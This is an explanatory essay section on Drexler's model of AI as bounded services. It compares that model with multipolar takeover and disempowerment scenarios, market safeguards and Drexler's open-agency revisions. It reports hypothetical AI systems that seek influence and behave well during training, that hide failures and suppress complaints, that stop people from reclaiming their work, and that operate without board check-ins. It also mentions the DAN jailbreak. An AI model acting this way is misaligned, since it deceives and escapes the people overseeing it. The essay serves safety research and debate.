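An AI system faces a similar choice when it can either do part of a job itself or call a separate service. In a hypothetical ten-step project, one general system can do each step for $10, while specialised services charge $7. Every handover between services costs extra, because somebody has to explain the job and check the result. There are nine handovers if the steps follow one another, but 45 pairs of steps to coordinate if each step has to stay consistent with all the others.

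| Conditions | One general system | Ten specialised services | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence, $2 per handover | $100 | $88 | Services |
| Steps in sequence, $5 per handover | $100 | $115 | General system |
| Every pair of steps coordinated, $2 per pair | $100 | $160 | General system |
| Steps in sequence, $2 per handover, general system improved to $8 per step | $80 | $88 | General system |

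If the steps run in sequence and the original prices hold, splitting the project is profitable as long as a handover costs less than about $3.33. Ngo's example of writing an essay, where every sentence depended on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, is closer to the case with 45 pairs, while Drexler's engineering examples are closer to a sequence. A better general system can make splitting unprofitable even if handovers cost no more than before.

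Hanson also concluded that anyone who thinks large AI firms are dangerous should start by removing whatever makes technology firms larger than they need to be. He listed incentives to pool patents, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them. He also mentioned the lack of common-carrier rules, which require a network to serve all customers on similar terms. This advice is awkward for people who want strict safety rules for AI, because a large firm can usually spread compliance costs more easily than a small one.

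Hanson's argument is about the size of firms, though, and a firm's size is weak evidence about the goals of its AI systems. A giant company could sell thousands of bounded services, and a three-person company could run an agent with an open-ended goal. Even if Hanson is right about firms, Drexler still needs his separate argument that services can do the work without long-term goals.

### Agoric computing

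Hanson thought Drexler's vision built on work Drexler had done three decades earlier with the computer scientist Mark Miller. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed "agoric" software, named after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. Programs would own computing resources, charge one another for services, and pass the costs on to whoever used the final product. For example, fast memory would rent for more, so a program would stay there only if its customers paid enough for quicker answers.

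Miller and Drexler took much of their case from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about what is worth doing is scattered among many people, and no central planner can collect it all, but prices let each person take account of what others want. Miller and Drexler thought computers were also becoming too complex for central planning.

"Markets and Computation" (1988) argued, citing Coase, that very small programs would spend more on accounting and negotiation than they could gain from trade, so they would group together into "firms" with simple internal rules. Large computer systems would then contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The paper already contained the make-or-buy question that Hanson later put to Drexler's critics.

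It also described how the boundaries between programs might disappear. A compiler, which turns the code people write into code a machine runs, can merge well-separated parts into one tangled but efficient program. Miller and Drexler suggested that compilers could do this in a market too, while the owner of each part still received a share of the income. The parts would stay separate in the accounts and in the design, but not in the running program. This poses a difficulty for the 2019 report's safety argument, which requires engineers to be able to inspect what passes between services while the services are running.

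The most direct precursor of the services model is a passage by Miller and Drexler on human society. They argued that society may be the most intelligent system known, since no individual could match what the computer industry does, yet society as a whole typically has no goals. They concluded that intelligence is separable from individuality, consciousness and will. In 2019, Drexler similarly argued that general ability need not belong to an agent.

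Unlike Drexler's later services, the programs in the 1988 market must make a profit to survive, and competition eliminates those that choose badly. A companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), compared markets with biological ecosystems as ways of evolving systems more competent than any that people could design directly. Drexler's translator has no use for more resources once the translation is finished, but a program that must keep making a profit might well use them. The older work therefore supports his claim about distributed intelligence better than his claim about bounded goals.

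### Workers who are copies of one another

Miller and Drexler noticed that a computer system can multiply copies of a specialised program almost instantly, and cut their number again "without human anguish". Copying lets one good specialised program serve any number of customers, but it helps a general system just as much, since its copies can fill every job at once.

Four months after Hanson's review, Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copying AGIs could remove the main obstacle to enormous firms. Fixed costs and network effects already favor large firms, and monopolists in different industries can gain by merging because they can then supply each other at cost, without a profit margin. But companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than the number of employees. Employees have their own interests, so they may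 withhold information or avoid work, and the firm has to pay other people to supervise them.

Economists call these principal-agent problems, where the principal is whoever wants the work done and the agent is whoever does it. In a company staffed by copies of an AGI loyal to the chief executive, nearly all of these problems would disappear, because the copies would share the same aims and could ask one another for whatever they needed to know. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy, and thought some governments might nationalise everything to try it.

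Shah found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGI that people could align with a particular person. He did not think it applied to CAIS, because each service would be optimised for its own task and there would probably be principal-agent problems between services. Dai agreed, and thought this counted against Drexler because competition would favour AGI if its copies avoided the costs that separate services have. Shah accepted that this undercut Drexler's claim that self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness, but said he had never found that claim very convincing. He thought the main argument for CAIS was that it seemed more technically feasible.

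Shah also doubted at first that conflicting interests made large companies inefficient. In his experience working in them, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand, and perfectly loyal copies might have the same difficulty. Dai replied with Hanson's idea of a firm whose divisions operate like separate companies under a chief executive who looks for rare chances to gain from coordinating them. Shah worried that the divisions would lose the benefit of competing with outside firms, though he guessed the effect was small. Dai pointed out that the firm could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money.

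Shah became more convinced that principal-agent problems were the larger cost. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, but had not answered when Dai asked what the other factors were. Dai also called the Soviet Union a cautionary tale about this kind of reasoning, since many Western intellectuals had expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

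This answers Hanson better than the objections he had quoted, because it starts from his economics and addresses whether AI would change one of the costs that keep firms small. But it depends on copies that reliably share their aims. If developers cannot produce such copies, an AI company might need as much supervision as a human one.

### Few suppliers, many services

The cost of training is the clearest reason to expect large units. Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that only a few firms could afford to train the best general models, and that a firm a hundred times behind the leader would have almost no market share. The critic in the comments thought AI could have become an economy of services that people combine like tools, but had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from three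 companies, although models that anyone can download are only months behind.

A few companies could supply the models without also dominating the services built on them. Barnett compared a general model to a human assistant, who can do many kinds of work in an economy that still divides labour into separate jobs. The critic agreed that a world with millions of adapted versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast, but in 2023 saw this happening only with smaller models, such as Meta's Llama.

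In an economy like that, many competing firms would rent from the same few suppliers, which could satisfy Hanson at the level of firms but worry him at the level of suppliers. This arrangement would also weaken one of Drexler's safeguards, because services built on the same model may share its faults and fail to detect them in one another. Another commenter recommended checking each piece of work with a model from a different lineage than the one that did it, which is harder when there are only a few lineages.

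Other economic changes favour smaller units. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could dramatically reduce the cost of using markets. Agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply, which could shift the line between what firms make and what they buy. In the ten-step illustration, lower contracting costs would mean that a handover costs $2 instead of $5, which makes the specialised services cheaper. But AI could also help a large firm supervise its own work, so cheaper contracts would not necessarily make firms smaller.

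Contracts may also remain incomplete even with better negotiators. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the rewards developers use to train AI with the contracts firms write. Neither can specify in advance everything the principal wants. Hanson's rule was to keep work inside the firm when a contract for it is hard to write. That helps an AI developer less, because a system trained in-house still learns from an incomplete specification. Work that is hard to specify is also a problem for Drexler, because a service's results stay bounded only if its task is well specified.

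### Hanson's economy of agents

Hanson had already described an economy of many artificial minds in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Its workers are "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Owners can copy ems and run them at different speeds, and the ems compete for jobs, work in firms and form friendships. An em is psychologically a person, with ambitions and long-term plans, so this is an economy of agents. Law, competition and reputation keep order, as in human societies, and that order doesn't depend on the workers having small goals.

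The closest thing in the book to one of Drexler's services is a "spur", a copy that an em makes of itself to do a short task, after which the copy ends or retires. Even with such a limited job, a spur remembers the original's whole life and wants what the original wanted. Drexler's translator needs no such memories or wants, and Drexler would consider it safer for that reason.

Hanson's view of firms also fits emulations (ems) better than other kinds of AI. Dai made this comparison after recalling Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which discusses groups of ems that act almost as one being. An organisation that gives each job to the em best at it will employ ems with different values, who have to bargain with and supervise one another. If it fills every job with copies of a single em, it loses those special talents. Copies of an AGI could probably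 specialise while still sharing their aims, so Dai expected their organisations to grow larger.

*The Age of Em* also supports Alexander's view, in *Book Review*, that Hanson's ideas come close to Drexler's thesis only when combined with tool AI. In the comments, Alexander said he did not recall Hanson ever claiming that the many small AIs would not be agents, but that this might be an oversight. The book suggests it was not, because Hanson imagined a whole economy run by artificial agents and expected ordinary economics to apply to it.

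## How does it compare with scenarios of many interacting AI systems?

Hanson's economy of emulations is one of several accounts in which AI transforms the world without a single system taking over. Writers on AI call a future "multipolar" if many actors or AI systems hold power and none dominates. Drexler's world of services would also be multipolar, and he thinks this would help people keep control, because they could inspect what passes between services and use one service to look for mistakes in another's work. But over the next few years, Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit warned that people in such a world might each control their own system without anyone controlling the overall result.

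### Competing superintelligences

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to multipolar outcomes, five years before Drexler's report. He compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because cars and tractors did their work more cheaply. If machines could do every human job, wages might likewise fall below what a person needs to live on. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and those who did might become very rich as the economy grew. Everyone else would depend on charity or the state.

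Bostrom's machine workers could be badly off too. Some of them are minds, such as emulated human brains, and their owners can keep copying them as long as an extra copy earns more than it costs to run. Competition between copies would push their pay down to that cost. In the bleakest version, competition eliminates everything unprofitable, perhaps including consciousness, which would leave a highly advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

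The services, as Drexler describes them, have no interests that competition could harm. But they could still make human workers unnecessary, as tractors did with horses, because a bounded service can replace a worker as completely as an emulation can. People whose work nobody needs lose bargaining power as well as income.

### A gradual arrival

Drexler's argument also depends on capable AI being widespread before anybody builds a dangerous agent. Christiano (2018) gave a reason to expect this in *Takeoff speeds*, ten months before the report came out. He argued that somebody will probably work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, and that the slightly worse version would already transform the economy and military power.

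Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so this "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a fast one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's essay revisits some of Hanson's old arguments and adds new ones, and Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

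The argument is about the pace of progress, so it only partly supports Drexler. Smooth progress could produce steadily better agents just as easily as steadily better services.

### Failure without a takeover

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories in which AI arrives gradually and people still lose control. The essay was published on 17 March 2019, after Drexler's report, but does not mention the report.

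The first story is about AI being better at measurable goals than at the things people actually care about, a worry that Alexander later connected with Drexler. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe, which it could do by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they automate the corrections, which also aim at something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, and even experts may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

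In the second story, some AI systems come out of training with a drive to gain influence. They do well in training because good performance gains them influence, and developers cannot easily tell them apart from systems that just do the job. They provide useful services for years. Then a war or a cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail at once. Other influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well, and the failures spread too widely for people to recover.

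Christiano partly agreed with Drexler about engineering, suggesting that avoiding end-to-end optimisation may help prevent influence-seeking because people would understand the systems' reasoning better. But once influence-seeking systems exist, "a messy distributed world" gives them more opportunities to expand. Suppressing them requires somebody they cannot fool. If they are more sophisticated than people, the defenders must be AI systems too, and training may lead those defenders to seek influence as well.

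This is a serious problem for Drexler's plan to have services check one another. He would answer that a system with a short, bounded task gains nothing from influence. That is true of the task it was assigned, but may not be true of whatever goal it picked up in training. Shah had raised the same possibility, using the term "inner optimizers."

People also might not be able to change their minds later. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Together, these AIs would be much more powerful than the people and could stop them from taking the work back.

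### Critch's production web

Two years after Christiano's essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described a catastrophe that no particular person or machine causes. It begins with software companies selling a product much like one of Drexler's services, a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can direct their staff and even resolve conflicts, so they automate most of their own jobs. Firms that keep relying on human managers fall behind.

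The automated firms negotiate faster than other firms, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities join up with robotic manufacturers that can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of these companies develops a version of the assistant that writes software, including upgrades to the assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

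At first people benefit, because the web sells them large quantities of goods very cheaply. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a useful record of their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts cannot help much either, because under competition law they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

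By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten their survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need anybody's approval, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate and keep up. The story ends the same way each time. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it does not matter who takes which step. He calls it "robust" because it continues even if somebody drops out, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one person wanders off. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept and commented as tkgilbert, explained that the structure of the market and roles such as producer and consumer explain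 the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half the economy belongs to companies whose boards review every major AI decision, and these companies grow by 5% a year. The other half skips the reviews and grows by 10%. After 30 years the careful companies still do these reviews, but their share has fallen from 50% to about 20%.

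Christiano was not convinced, and asked in the comments why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI systems really served its shareholders. He argued that a loyal AI chief executive could grow the company just as fast and then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, and could also warn the board about where things were heading. In his view, if it did neither, the problem was ordinary misalignment in individual systems, and researchers should work on that.

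Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that even slight misalignment can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined a company's board telling its AI chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings were slowing the company down. The AI warns that it will follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would prefer that they all slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it. He therefore wanted more research on how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain with one another.

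Critch's story assumes that consulting people slows AI systems down a lot. If loyal systems can consult people and still compete, Christiano is right and the web need not form. If consultation does slow them down that much, Critch's boards face the problem that Ngo and Gwern had raised about human supervision. Bounded services would not solve it, since each could perform its task exactly as specified while the boards kept shortening the reviews.

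A later reviewer required everyone they mentored on alignment to study Critch's post, but thought it assumed too much efficiency, since large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. The reviewer also wrote that the main insight "was already present in Drexler's work", but that the report was so unreadable that nobody cared. That gives Drexler a little too much credit, because although he warned that coupled services might behave like an agent nobody intended, *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the ways such a world could fail among the questions he leaves underexplored. Critch's post does not name Drexler.

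### Box inversion

Kulveit's work is directly connected to Drexler. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) introduces Kulveit as a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies systems made up of people and AIs. In late 2018, researchers from several organisations met at a retreat to work out why they disagreed about AI safety. The central participants were Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason. In *Box inversion hypothesis*, Kulveit (2020) proposed that many of the problems that worried the two sides were the same ones seen from opposite directions.

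In the traditional picture, a powerful AI is in a box with people outside, and the danger is that the box will burst. In the box inversion picture, people and their values are in the box, surrounded by an economy of AI services that might crush it. The name comes from circle inversion, a geometrical operation that swaps the inside of a circle with the outside. In a circle of radius r, a point at distance d from the centre moves along the line from the centre through that point to distance r²/d. If the radius is 1, a point half a unit from the centre moves to 2 units away. Positions and sizes change, but circles that crossed before still cross afterwards.

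Kulveit's best-explained example pairs "demons" with "molochs". A demon is an unwanted optimizer inside an AI system, much like the inner optimizers that worried Shah. Training selects for a high score, but the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. When part of the system comes to exploit that imperfection, training rewards and strengthens that part.

A moloch is a competition that traps its participants, such as scientists applying for grants. The funding body's search is also imperfect, because it wants the best research but has to judge it from applications. Suppose 100 scientists compete for 20 grants and each spends a week on the application. One scientist gains an advantage by spending three weeks, so the others do the same. The group now spends 300 weeks instead of 100 applying for the same 20 grants. Anybody who goes back to one week will probably lose, and those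 who keep polishing their applications get the money and stay in the field.

An unwanted optimiser can form inside a single AI system or across many interacting ones, where it is called a moloch. Both cases involve an imperfect search, a way to exploit it, and feedback that rewards the exploitation. In *Box inversion hypothesis*, Kulveit says that with many interacting systems, the problem of sub-agents becomes one of "super-agents". Testing each service separately would not reveal a moloch, because no single service contains it.

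A second essay, *Box inversion revisited* (Kulveit, 2023), applies the idea to Drexler's safeguards. Drexler's world has security services to stop anybody from building something catastrophic. They must be strong enough to protect people without turning against them, and must stay that way while everything around them becomes more powerful. Kulveit compares this to keeping a single superintelligence willing to accept correction. The security services might be overpowered, become a dictatorship of the kind Steiner described, or develop into something no human understands.

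Kulveit also questions how well people could understand what services exchange with each other. In Kulveit's account of Drexler's model, a catalogue matches each request to the service that can fulfil it, and anyone who requests a service to destroy the world gets arrested. Few dangerous requests would be so obvious. A government trying to prevent a hostile state from developing AGI, for example, might not know whether to monitor orders for "ferrofluidic vacuum rotary feedthroughs". As more services sell only to other services, more of the catalogue will consist of entries like this one. People would then need automated interpreters to inspect it, and they would have to trust those interpreters too.

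Box inversion is still an analogy, and Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory formal version. It suggests that dividing an AI into services may move a problem without removing it, but it does not show that many systems are more dangerous than one. Kulveit nevertheless guessed in October 2023 that most of the unaddressed existential risk came from ecosystems of AI, because known techniques might be enough to make a roughly human-level system almost aligned with the company that built it.

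### Gradual disempowerment

*Box inversion revisited* points out that workers in developed countries receive about 60% of national income, which helps keep the economy responsive to what people want. Kulveit asks what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a longer paper whose lead author is also Kulveit, extends the question to governments and culture.

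Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Companies need people as workers and customers, and a culture spreads only if people pass it on. People can vote, strike or take their money elsewhere, but this pressure works partly because institutions need them. As AI takes over each role, institutions have less reason to serve people. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

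Unlike Critch's scenario, the one Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require a closed network of companies to form. The AI systems can remain tools that institutions use, and no system has to seek power. This makes the argument especially relevant to CAIS, since comprehensive services could by definition replace people in every role. Drexler expects people to keep choosing among the options that services offer, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to ask which people would still have enough power for their choices to matter.

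### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, treats a multipolar route to AGI as a practical safety problem. It argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI" and cites Drexler's model as a precedent.

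In their example, four agents produce a financial report. The first takes the request and asks the second to find company filings and market news. The third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough agents and a good way of finding the right one for each job, the network might be able to do anything a person can, and it might reach that point without anybody noticing.

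Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Individual models have uneven abilities, and a single top model costs too much for most jobs. Progress has weakened the first reason. They note that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second reason still holds as long as cheaper models are good enough for most work.

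Tomašev and colleagues differ from Drexler in allowing the parts of the system to be agents with incentives of their own. They suggest that these agents might combine into a "group agent" with goals that none of its members has, much as people form a corporation. Drexler had argued that a collection of services need not become an agent, while Tomašev and colleagues think designers must prepare for the possibility that it will.

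*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), also from Google DeepMind, extends the idea beyond human-level AI. It lists four routes to systems more capable than large human organisations: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and large groups of agents. It cites Drexler for the possibility that such groups emerge from a market in AI services and tools without anybody designing them. The agents on this route already have human-level general intelligence, so the report cites Drexler in support of a process that starts with the kind of agent his services were supposed to make unnecessary.

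Genewein and colleagues also write that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, because the members are usually general models with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Such a team gets work done faster, but it lacks the limits on each part's abilities that Drexler relied on for safety.

| Account | Units | Source of general capability | Who sets the goals | What goes wrong | Link to Drexler's report |
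|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS (2019) | Bounded services | Services that develop new services | Clients | Misuse, unintended agents | – |
| Bostrom's multipolar chapter (2014) | Competing machine intelligences, including emulations | Each machine may be fully general | Owners, the machines themselves and competition | Wages collapse, and competition removes what people value | Predates it |
| *Takeoff speeds* (2018) | AI systems of any kind | Steady improvement | Left open | Left open | Predates it |
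| *What failure looks like* (2019) | Trained systems throughout society | Machine learning | People at first, then measurable targets and influence-seeking systems | Slow loss of control, or a sudden cascade of failures | Does not mention it |
| Critch (2021) | Automated companies | Trade and software that improves itself | Owners, under competitive pressure | Production continues at people's expense | Does not mention it |
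| Box inversion (2020, 2023) | Services and automated companies | The ecosystem as a whole | People, until the system drifts | Molochs, or security services that fail | Builds on it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | AI systems within institutions | AI that replaces people role by role | Institutions that need people less and less | People lose their influence | Kulveit is lead author |
| Tomašev and colleagues (2025) | Agents below human level | Delegation and trade between agents | Users, owners and possibly group agents | Collusion, cascades, AGI that nobody notices | Cites it as a precedent |
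| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Agents at human level | Coordination among many agents | Designers, markets or group agents | Group behaviour that nobody can predict or steer | Cites it on markets for services |

### Designing the market

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to combining Drexler's hope with Critch's fear. They think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the transactions between agents without understanding what happens inside each one. But they expect this advantage only if somebody designs the market to provide it.

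The proposed market would be separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, with monitored channels between them. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if agents began to multiply or accumulate resources unusually fast. Agents would also pay for the harm they caused others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for other users.

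These market rules are one of four layers of defence, along with safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. The plan works best if the layers fail independently. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, all four together would miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they all miss the same events.

Agents are likely to share blind spots if most of them are copies of the same model. The paper counts copying as an advantage, for much the same reason as Dai. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when such agents make the same mistake, they can appear to have checked one another's work and agreed.

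Competition could also weaken the safeguards of a market that was meant to restrain it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive than a careless rival, and that agents might make more decisions than human overseers could review. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper they draw on, treats an unplanned market that is fully open to the human economy as the default, so people would have to build a safer one deliberately.

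Critch's third version of the production web includes a problem that careful design within one country cannot solve. In this version, governments do demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks, but some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rapidly. The stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

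## How did Drexler revise the model after large language models?

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and within four years language models had become the most general AI systems anyone had built. On 10 July 2023, Drexler reviewed the report in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He concluded that its abstract model fitted the AI of 2023 quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

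He also described the report's aim more modestly than he had in 2019, calling the reframing an addition to existing work on agents, which he assumed was important.

### What held up and what did not

The retrospective summarises 28 of the report's 40 sections and comments on each in light of language models. The following comments matter most for the earlier disputes.

| Argument in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 | Result |
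|---|---|---|
| Learning and competence are separable | Language models learn a great deal without acting at all | Strengthened |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | "This has happened" | Held up |
| AI will help to develop AI | Language models produce training data for other models and feedback on their behaviour | Held up so far |
| Affordable computers can match the brain's processing power | The comparison now extends to more obviously intellectual tasks | Strengthened |
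| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general technology can provide many different services | Not anticipated |
| AI may have to act in human-like environments to gain human-like skills | Models can acquire most of this knowledge from data | Not anticipated |
| Intelligence does not require long-term goals | True, but a model can play a character that has them | Held up, with a new danger |
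| Agents only hide the complexity of services | One system can contain very broad abilities | Weakened |
| Agents offer no compelling value | Still true, but they may be easier to build than he had thought | Partly revised |
| People can oversee fast, automated research | Research of this kind has not yet occurred | Untested |

Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model to medical questions or programming with further training, or just with instructions. He cited research in which small models trained for a single task outperformed much larger ones. With this argument, Drexler answers part of Barnett's criticism in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, but he also accepts Barnett's order of events, in which the general model comes first and the specialised versions follow.

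Drexler also made a less comforting revision, about the pressure to acquire resources. He still thought that a system with a bounded task had no reason to seek power. But people run more copies of systems they like, and those copies use more computers and affect more of the world. Over many generations of products, this selection could favour systems that behave as though they wanted to spread, even if no individual system has that goal.

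It is easier than it may seem to conclude that Drexler's model fits large language models, because the report defines a service by the job it does and leaves open how it works. One network that translates, writes code and summarises documents therefore provides three services. Nearly any useful AI product of 2023 would have fitted this definition. Many of the comments say only that current practice is consistent with the original argument.

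Some of the report's claims were testable, though. Drexler had argued that broad ability could arrive without a system that had its own goals, and GPT-4, as most people used it in mid-2023, was good evidence for that. He had also expected developers to build broad ability by combining narrow parts, and the evidence went against this. His main answer to Shah had been his point about hidden complexity, which he now said language models undercut "significantly (but not decisively)". He therefore concedes more to his 2019 critics in the retrospective than its conclusion suggests.

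It also skips sections 26 to 37, which Drexler considered outside its focus or too broad to summarise. These sections include his account of how leaders would use planning services and his plan for unopposed preparation, which McCluskey and Wei Dai had found among the least convincing parts of the report.

### Building a factory with an open agency

Five months before the retrospective, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) had given the services idea a more definite structure. An open agency is a system in which separate AI components propose, criticise and carry out plans, and people choose among the plans. Drexler thought the structure suited large projects that need several skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but that a single agent could be adequate for driving a car or playing a board game.

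Suppose a company wants a battery factory within three years for at most $500 million. The figures are invented, but the stages follow Drexler's model.

1. The company gives several generative models a prompt containing the goal, the budget and perhaps some examples of factories it likes. The models produce 40 plans.
2. Other models criticise the plans. One checks the costs, another looks for safety hazards, and a third looks for misleading claims. They recommend rejecting 36 of the plans.
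3. The directors compare the remaining four, with help from models that explain the trade-offs, and choose one.
4. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps. One has $30 million and six months to buy steel, for example, and its job ends when the steel arrives.
5. Independent monitors compare the results with the plan. They discover that the site needs deeper foundations, so the planning models suggest changes, the critics examine them, and the directors choose again.

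The written plan carries the project's purpose from one stage to the next, and the directors decide whether to change it, so no component has to pursue the factory as its own goal for three years. This explains more concretely than the report did who keeps a long project on course when every service has a short job.

Drexler argues that the arrangement makes several familiar safety problems easier. The directors can change the goal by writing a new prompt, and the planning models have no incentive to preserve the old one. Plans must be clear enough for other systems to act on, and people can reject any that are badly explained. An agent with a fixed budget and deadline gains little from extra power. People also get many chances to correct mistakes, whereas they might have only one chance to set the goal of a dominant agent.

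The structure resembles the plan maker and plan executor that Shah and Wei Dai discussed in 2019, with critics and people added between them. Wei Dai's warning still applies, because somebody in a hurry could leave out the people.

### What readers made of it

An early commenter asked whether so many human decisions would make an open agency too slow to stop a hostile AI, or too expensive for most work. Another replied that models of human preferences could evaluate the plans, so the system could run in real time. They also guessed that the extra checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and that companies liable for their AI's mistakes would pay for it. The commenter who had raised the question then apologised for assuming that actual people would make the decisions. But Drexler wrote the following month that choice in this model "is a human function", so that assumption was right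 and the worry about speed remains.

In the most detailed criticism posted under *The Open Agency Model*, a commenter accused Drexler of caricaturing unified agents. The commenter argued that developers could also give a unified agent a budget and a deadline and require it to write down its plans, and that any general AI would probably have several components anyway. Having many parts doesn't make a system's goals easy to change either; corporations and totalitarian states, for example, are hard to reform. The commenter added that a system can drift toward outcomes nobody wants even if every component behaves well, and asked for an analysis of particular designs.

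Several of Drexler's safeguards come from limiting tasks and checking plans, and developers can do both with one agent. A separate critic lets a system other than the planner judge the plan, which helps only if the critic is really independent.

Another reader calculated how little people communicate by choosing among finished plans. A choice among N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits, so the directors who pick one of four plans supply at most two bits. A choice among four billion plans would supply only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. The reader suggested showing people plans in pairs and using each answer to improve the next pair. Four billion plans would then yield about two billion bits. The calculation leaves out the original prompt and the later revisions, where people can say much more about what they want, but it suggests that those stages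 matter more than the choice among finished plans.

A more sympathetic reader compared the model to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have defined roles and carry out a fairly stable set of tasks. Organisations have long tried to get reliable results from people whose aims they do not control. The reader acknowledged that the analogy between AI systems and officials has limits.

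### One model in many roles

Drexler's *Role Architectures*, published on 30 March 2023, expands on his earlier note that an open agency describes roles, not the systems that fill them. It argues that one general language model can be the planner, the critic and the worker, with different instructions for each role. If the roles differ enough, developers can train a separate version of the model for each. The model can also help design the arrangement.

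This is a large change from 2019. The report's translator was safe partly because it could only translate. A general model used as a translator can also write malware, so its safety depends on the limits developers set on what information it gets, what it is allowed to do and what it can remember. A mistake in those limits can make all of the model's abilities available.

Drexler thought language models were the best case for safety in one way, because they had strong abilities and no built-in goals, and the worst in another, because they would readily adopt almost any goal. They had learned from many stories in which an AI tries to conquer the world, and could play that role. Bing's chatbot had behaved badly under the persona "Sydney", and users had found a prompt called DAN that led ChatGPT to ignore its rules.

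He attributed these failures partly to the job the models were given. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it, whereas a model that checks building costs has a limited range of inputs and possible actions, and only has to be reliable in that role. The rest of the structure should catch its occasional serious mistakes before they do much harm.

*Role Architectures* also recommends that models work in episodes, each starting from the same state with no memory of earlier jobs. Some work needs lasting records, such as a shared library of engineering designs, and Drexler wanted people to be able to read and audit them. He warned that this might make the systems less capable. He also noted that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. Wei Dai had made the same observation about a plan to cure cancer, but saw it as a reason to worry.

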